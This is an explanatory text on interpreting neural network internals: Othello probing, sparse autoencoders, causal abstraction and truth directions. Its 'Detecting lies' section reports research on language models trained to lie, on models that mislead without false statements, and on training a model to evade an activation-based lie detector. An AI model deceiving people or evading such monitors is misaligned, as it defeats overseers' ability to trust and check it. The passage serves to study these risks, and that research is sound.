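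Knowing which activations to change can be hard in a large model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method, the Jacobian lens, that labels activations by their effects. It estimates how a small change at one layer would, on average, change the final layer, and therefore which tokens the model would become more likely to produce. Researchers can then add the direction for a token to steer the model towards the corresponding concept. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the labels were most informative from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. The labels can still be ambiguous. For example, "photoperiodism", the response of plants to the length of the day, may span several tokens. If the lens finds only "photo", the activations could represent photoperiodism or photographs.

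### A network that learned Othello

In a board game, experimenters know the complete state of the environment at every step. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player therefore has to know the colours on the board, which keep changing.

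Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, and the network had to predict the next one. The team did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the team trained another network without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The second network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

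The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than their 26.7 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, but over 25 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

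To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activations to change one square at a time. For example, they took a game with a white disc on E6 and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. Later layers still received information from before the edit and could restore the original colour, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end. They then worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board. If there were N legal moves, they took the N moves to which the network gave the highest probability, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

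Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors. If the edits had done nothing, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, so it had never appeared in training. The network averaged 0.06 errors in these cases, compared with 2.59 if the edits had done nothing.

These results make it unlikely that the activations carry only a list of legal moves. Changing the colour of one disc makes different moves legal in different games, and the network's predictions changed to match.

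### Mine or black?

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe can read the board state from the same network almost perfectly with different labels. It labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

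| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues (%) | Nanda and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4 |

Writing colour and turn as numbers shows why the labels matter. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product *m* = *ct* is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

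| Disc | Player to move | *c* | *t* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally common, *m*, *c* and *t* each average 0. The average of *mc* is also 0, because *mc* = *c*²*t* = *t*. So *m* and *c* are uncorrelated, and knowing whose disc it is doesn't help us predict its colour unless we also know whose turn it is.

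Suppose the activations contain ownership, *m*, and turn, *t*. A linear probe can't recover the colour, *c*, from them, because the best linear estimate of *c* is 0 in every case. But *c* = |*m* + *t*| − 1 in all four cases, and a non-linear probe needs only two hidden units to compute an absolute value. Li's non-linear probes could therefore have been computing the colour from ownership and turn.

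The accuracy figures fit this explanation. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li's data were empty. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53 per cent of squares plus half of the other 47, or about 76 per cent. Nanda's linear probes for black and white were right 75 per cent of the time.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations at each layer. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, it averaged 0.02 errors. The "mine" direction should make a disc count as black on black's turns and as white on white's turns, which a fixed direction for "black" couldn't do. The team also found parts of the network's attention mechanism that used only every second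 move, and therefore only one player's moves.

Experiments could answer this question about content, but no measure of information could, because ownership and turn together carry exactly the same information as colour and turn. The case for "mine" rests on how the network stores the information and what happens when experimenters change it. Representing ownership also suits the task, since one rule for legal moves then works for both players.

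Tests cannot rule out every competing description. A disc is "mine" exactly when it has the same colour as the next disc to be placed, so the two descriptions agree in every game. Nanda and colleagues add that what counts as a natural description may depend on the observer. They imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

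The network doesn't always need the whole board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

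### Does the network use the board for anything else?

The edits show that the network uses information about the board to predict moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello also rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small set of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels.

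If a network learns in terms of the board, it should make the same prediction for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often make different predictions for lists that lead to different positions. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

| Transformer | Same position, same prediction | Different positions, different predictions |
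|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained on Othello first | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict moves therefore hadn't made the transformer any more likely to rely on the board in a new task. But like all the other networks in the study, it was more likely to confuse two positions if the same moves were legal in both. Networks trained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This suggests that the networks carried over something closer to a list of possible next moves than to a full picture of the board.

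These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. A network's activations can contain information about the board as well as other information, such as the order of the moves, and further training may use the latter. The test also changes the network's weights, so it measures what the network learns easily rather than what its activations represented before. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which tested seven language models with new probing methods, reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching activations to the board without labelled examples. Information about the board therefore seems common in networks that learn the game, even if they don't use it for every task.

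Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. When the team gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law. The transformer had learned to predict orbits without learning the physics behind them.

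### Misrepresentation in a network

The Othello network would misrepresent the board if its activations for a square were in the "mine" state when the moves so far had left an opponent's disc there. Li's and Nanda's teams produced such cases by editing the activations. For example, the moves put a white disc on E6, but the edited activations stand for a black one, and the network predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. We can predict the network's mistakes from the false content, as we could predict the rover's mistakes at Purgatory from its false position.

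The activations can misrepresent the board even though the experimenters caused the error, just as the rover's stored position would still be wrong if someone had corrupted it. This requires that the activations represented the board in the first place, and there is a good case on Shea's theory that they did. Predicting legal moves is plausibly a task function of the network, because the network succeeds across a huge range of games and training has stabilised that success. The correlation between these activations and the board helps explain how it succeeds.

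Whether an apparent error is a real one can depend on what we take the activations to represent. Suppose they indicate a black disc in a corner where the disc is white, but the difference doesn't affect which moves are legal. This is a mistake if the activations represent the board, but not if they represent only the legal moves. The edits suggest that they represent the board, at least while the network is predicting moves.

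The edits don't show that the network ever misrepresents the board without interference. Nanda's probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, but this may have been either because the network had some squares wrong or because it stopped working out the whole board when it could find legal moves more simply. A better test would start from the rare games in which the network predicts an illegal move. If that move would be legal on the board that the probe reads, and correcting the wrong square in the activations makes the network stop predicting it, then a false representation of the board would explain the mistake.

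## Why do readings of neural networks remain uncertain?

Experimenters could test what the Othello network represents because they knew the rules of the game and the true board after every move. For a large language model, nobody has a list of the things its activations might represent, or of the directions that might represent them. Researchers are therefore unsure both which directions represent something and what those directions represent.

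### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

To find vehicles without choosing their contents in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If *h* is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ) and *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d.

Each entry of *z* is the strength of one direction, and the function σ sets most entries to 0. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* so that *ĥ* is as close as possible to *h*. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and give it a label, such as "percent signs".

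Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the seed affects which directions an autoencoder learns. They used different seeds to train two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 directions, on the same activations from a small language model, Pythia 160M. They then paired the directions of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A direction counted as shared if it had the same partner by both its encoder and its decoder weights, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the directions were shared, and 30 per cent for larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B.

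Some of the unshared directions were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no close match for it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the directions in each one appeared in none of the others. They concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

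These percentages also depend on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with longer training and fell when the list of directions was longer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9 and also found that overlap rose with training, reaching about 20 per cent after 200 million activations. A low percentage may therefore be partly due to short training.

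The best evidence that different autoencoders find some of the same directions comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each direction in one reappeared in the others. On average, a direction reappeared about 75 per cent of the time, but many reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable directions harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions tended to respond to surface details, such as particular strings of letters.

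Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from different seeds lie in much the same part of activation space. For example, suppose one autoencoder finds three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No direction in one list has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so the 0.7 rule counts none of them as shared. Yet either list can describe every point in the same three-dimensional space. In such a case, the vehicle may be the whole space, and there may be no fact about which directions in it are the real ones. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when several ways of grouping the same spikes predict behaviour equally well.

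Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs or cells depending on their purpose, without asking which is the real mechanism. This is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour. It is less reassuring for anyone who hoped to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous, because a different random seed might produce a different list.

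### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction avoids part of this problem by starting with a hypothesis about the variables a network uses, then swapping activations to test it. But the experimenter still needs a map from activations to those variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

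The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations at each layer identify the input. A complicated enough map can use them to identify the input, compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in one coordinate, with the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the map has to be inverted to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. The proof also assumes that each possible output can be reached from some activations at every layer, so the inverted map can return activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues build such a map layer by layer. They also assume that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has room for all the algorithm's variables.

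Suppose the network that adds three numbers starts by adding the last two, but we want to show that it starts by computing S, the sum of the first two. The map recognises the activations for the input 1, 2, 3 and records that S is 3, and for 4, 5, 6 it records 9. When we set S to 9 in the first run, the map returns activations that make the network output 12. The hypothesis passes every test of this kind, even though the map, not the network, adds the first two numbers.

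Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. Using non-linear maps, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task.

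Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, because such a map can't look up each input separately. In the experiments, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the network's ability as it learned the task. However, researchers need a reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Researchers may therefore miss a variable that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but they can find variables that it doesn't use if they allow any map.

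*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even a contrived map between a network and an algorithm shows, in a minimal sense, that the network implements the algorithm, but adds that the map may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression, and can then compare the two answers. If she really works in these steps, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A map that has only memorised the activations for faces gives us no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on one set of names did badly on new names. Testing on new inputs therefore rules out many contrived maps, and a penalty for complexity rules out others.

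Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. Its activation *g* is −3 when a sentence is about a man and 3 when it is about a woman, but the neuron has no connections to anything later in the model. Another activation, *n*, controls the verb, so that the model predicts "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. For "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", *n* is −1, but *g* is −3 for the first and 3 for the second.

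Now suppose the map uses a direction halfway between *g* and *n*. Copying the woman's value along this direction into the man's sentence adds 3 to both activations, which raises *n* to 2 and changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, although it predicts "is" for both sentences without the swap. Sutter, Yao and their colleagues call this kind of false match a parasite feature, and found examples in real language models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A high score in a swapping experiment is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of how a network works.

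### What does a truth direction represent?

Even if researchers agree on a vehicle, they may disagree about its content. In many language models, a linear probe can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. But true statements usually have other properties too, and the table shows how truth and these properties can occur separately.

| Statement and setting | True | Commonly believed | Likely in this text | Believed by the speaker |
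|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an encyclopaedia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "People use only a tenth of their brains", in a casual chat | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "The Earth goes round the Sun", from a model playing an ancient astronomer | yes | yes | no | no |
| "7 + 6 = 11", in a quiz that rewards wrong answers | no | no | yes | no |

A probe trained only on statements like the one about Paris and their opposites could be tracking any of these four properties.

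One early method, contrast-consistent search, tried to find a model's knowledge without using any labels. It gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe to assign probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ to the two versions. The probe had to minimise

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one towards 0. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both terms perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it has an odd number. Both terms are then 0, although the probe does not track truth.

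Unsupervised probes can pick up a different feature from the one researchers are looking for. In one experiment, researchers asked a language model, Chinchilla 70B, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes detected her opinion. Even when the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes picked up her opinion on the relevant examples.

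In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two probing methods, including contrast-consistent search, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued on conceptual grounds that such methods would probably fail even if language models have beliefs.

More recently, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the columns of the table experimentally in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. To stop probes from relying on differences between the prompts, the team also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They tested eight existing probes, and many then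 failed to distinguish true answers from false ones.

To find out why, they tested cases where truth conflicted with each of three other properties. In one test, earlier examples made a false answer more likely than a true one. In another, the model's character privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, only the false answer followed the instructions. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". Every existing probe failed at least one test. The team then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and this probe passed all three.

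The new probe is better evidence of a direction that represents truth, but the direction may represent something else. The team kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the true answer was always the one the assistant would normally give, and probably the one most people believe in most cases. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the examples in their training data. Testing the probe on a popular misconception that the assistant repeats would help distinguish truth from these alternatives.

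*Social Priors* (2026) provides evidence that a truth direction can follow what a model has learned to accept. It fitted the direction on an ordinary model, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it to copies that had learned different accounts of the world. If the direction follows what a copy accepts, negating a claim should lower its score when the copy accepts the claim and raise it when the copy rejects it. This happened in all 12 testable cases.

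### Detecting lies

On one standard definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector has to read the speaker's beliefs. A probe that tracks the beliefs of a character the model is playing will miss falsehoods that the character accepts, and one that tracks common opinion may treat an unpopular truth as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, because users receive the same false information whatever the character. That is a sensible choice for safety, but nothing in the activations requires it.

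A detector may also work only on the kinds of lies that its designers tried. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of their answers. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt gave them a reason to. A detector that read the written reasoning was 82 per cent accurate (guessing would give 50), partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to check the models' beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

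The belief may also not exist until someone asks about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model supposedly picks a secret word. Experimenters interrupted the game at different points to ask for the word, and the answer drifted. They inferred that the model's belief was changing, but the model may never have settled on a word, in which case each answer showed only what it favoured when they asked.

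Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three models and found that some could reliably mislead people without stating anything false. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can train a model to evade a detector that reads its activations, and recommends using such a detector only alongside other checks. A reading can still be a useful warning if we know what errors it makes on similar models in similar situations, but it can't establish by itself that a model is honest.

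### Words or the world?

Perhaps nothing inside a language model represents Paris or the Sun, because all its states are about words. The main reason to think so is that pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for predicting text. Suppose a town was founded in 1852, but 70 per cent of the texts that date its founding say 1850. To predict these texts well, a model should give "1850" a probability of 0.7. If we made its internal state a better guide to the real date, its predictions would get worse. By Shea's test, the state's correlation with what people write explains the model's success more directly than the state's correlation with the town does.

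In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's vectors, or lists of activations, could be about things in the world without getting their meaning from human readers. They distinguish this from other senses of "grounding", such as a connection to sight or movement. In their view, adding a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for vectors to have this kind of meaning. Drawing on theories that explain what a state represents by its function, they argue that training can give a model's states functions that involve the world.

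Their clearest case is training on human preferences, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. If raters check the town's date and prefer the answer 1852, a state that tracks the real date leads to better ratings. Training can then give that state the function of getting the date right, even though the model still receives and produces only text.

One objection is that raters reward what they think is true, so the state may represent their opinions rather than the facts. A defender can reply, as Millikan does about the frog, that raters' mistakes don't change what the state represents as long as their approval usually depends on the facts. Whether it does varies by topic. A rater can run a computer program to find out whether it works, but may be unable to tell whether a plausible paragraph about medieval trade is true.

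Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pretraining alone can be enough in limited domains. The Othello network gives their claim some support, because it had to keep track of the board to predict moves. However, its game records contained no illegal moves, so matching the records never conflicted with following the rules. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law also shows that good predictions don't guarantee a grasp of the underlying laws. Williams and colleagues leave open whether language models represent causal facts about things in the world or only patterns in the use of words. The answer may differ between models, and between topics within one model.

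### Do models converge on one reality?

If networks with different designs and training data develop similar internal structures, one explanation is that they are all learning about the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this explanation as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato, who thought that the things we perceive reflect a deeper reality.

To compare two networks, we can't simply match their activations, because the networks may have different numbers of units. Instead, we measure how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs. For network *f* and inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, a simple measure is

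K_f(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ),

which multiplies the activations for the two inputs unit by unit and adds the products. The table of all these values is called a kernel. One way to score the alignment of two kernels is

A = Σ K_f K_g / √(Σ K_f² × Σ K_g²),

where each sum runs over all the pairs. The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. With this approach, we can compare a network that sees photographs with one that reads their captions. Huh and colleagues reported that alignment rises as models get larger and better, even between models of images and models of text.

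But a network's size alone can raise such a score. Suppose two networks have random, unrelated activations, scaled so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. The similarities between different inputs vary around 0 and shrink toward 0 as the number of units grows. Both kernels therefore approach the same table, with 1s along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With *N* inputs and *D* units in each network, the score is about *D*/(*D* + *N*). For 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.09 if each network has 100 units and 0.91 if each has 10,000. Other scores are affected differently.

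*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a correction for scale by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that chance correlations become more common as models grow. After they corrected for this, many of the reported signs of convergence disappeared. They took the remaining similarities to show that models converge on local structures that matter for their tasks. They call this the Aristotelian view, in contrast to the Platonic one.

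Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would not determine what the networks represent. Alignment compares networks with one another, so it has the same disjunction problem as any theory based on correlation alone. Two guards at the same greenhouse might go into the alarm state on the same nights, including every night when a coat stand looks like a person. We couldn't tell from their agreement whether the alarm state represents intruders or silhouettes.

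In a more modest version of Huh's hypothesis, models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever produces their data. Alignment that remains after the correction for scale would be some evidence for this version. It could also help researchers find vehicles, since a structure that appears in many networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Landau and Keren recommend finding out what such a structure represents by studying how it affects later processing and contributes to a network's success or failure at a particular task.

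### Stating how strong a claim is

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state what quantity would answer their question, which changes to the network would reveal it, and which hypotheses they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They call such a set of hypotheses an equivalence class. They also distinguish correlations from effects, and average effects from claims about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, even if changing a direction generally makes answers more truthful, it might not have corrected a particular false answer.

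By these standards, a sparse autoencoder shows that one set of directions can reconstruct a model's activations, but not that it is the only one. A label that predicts when a direction is active does not establish what the direction does in the model. Joshi and colleagues add that automatic labels can score well even on random structure. The results of Sutter's two teams suggest that researchers using causal abstraction should also report which maps they allowed and whether the match held for new inputs.

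The available experiments limit what researchers can distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, only a white cat or a black dog could separate the two features in Armstrong's pictures.
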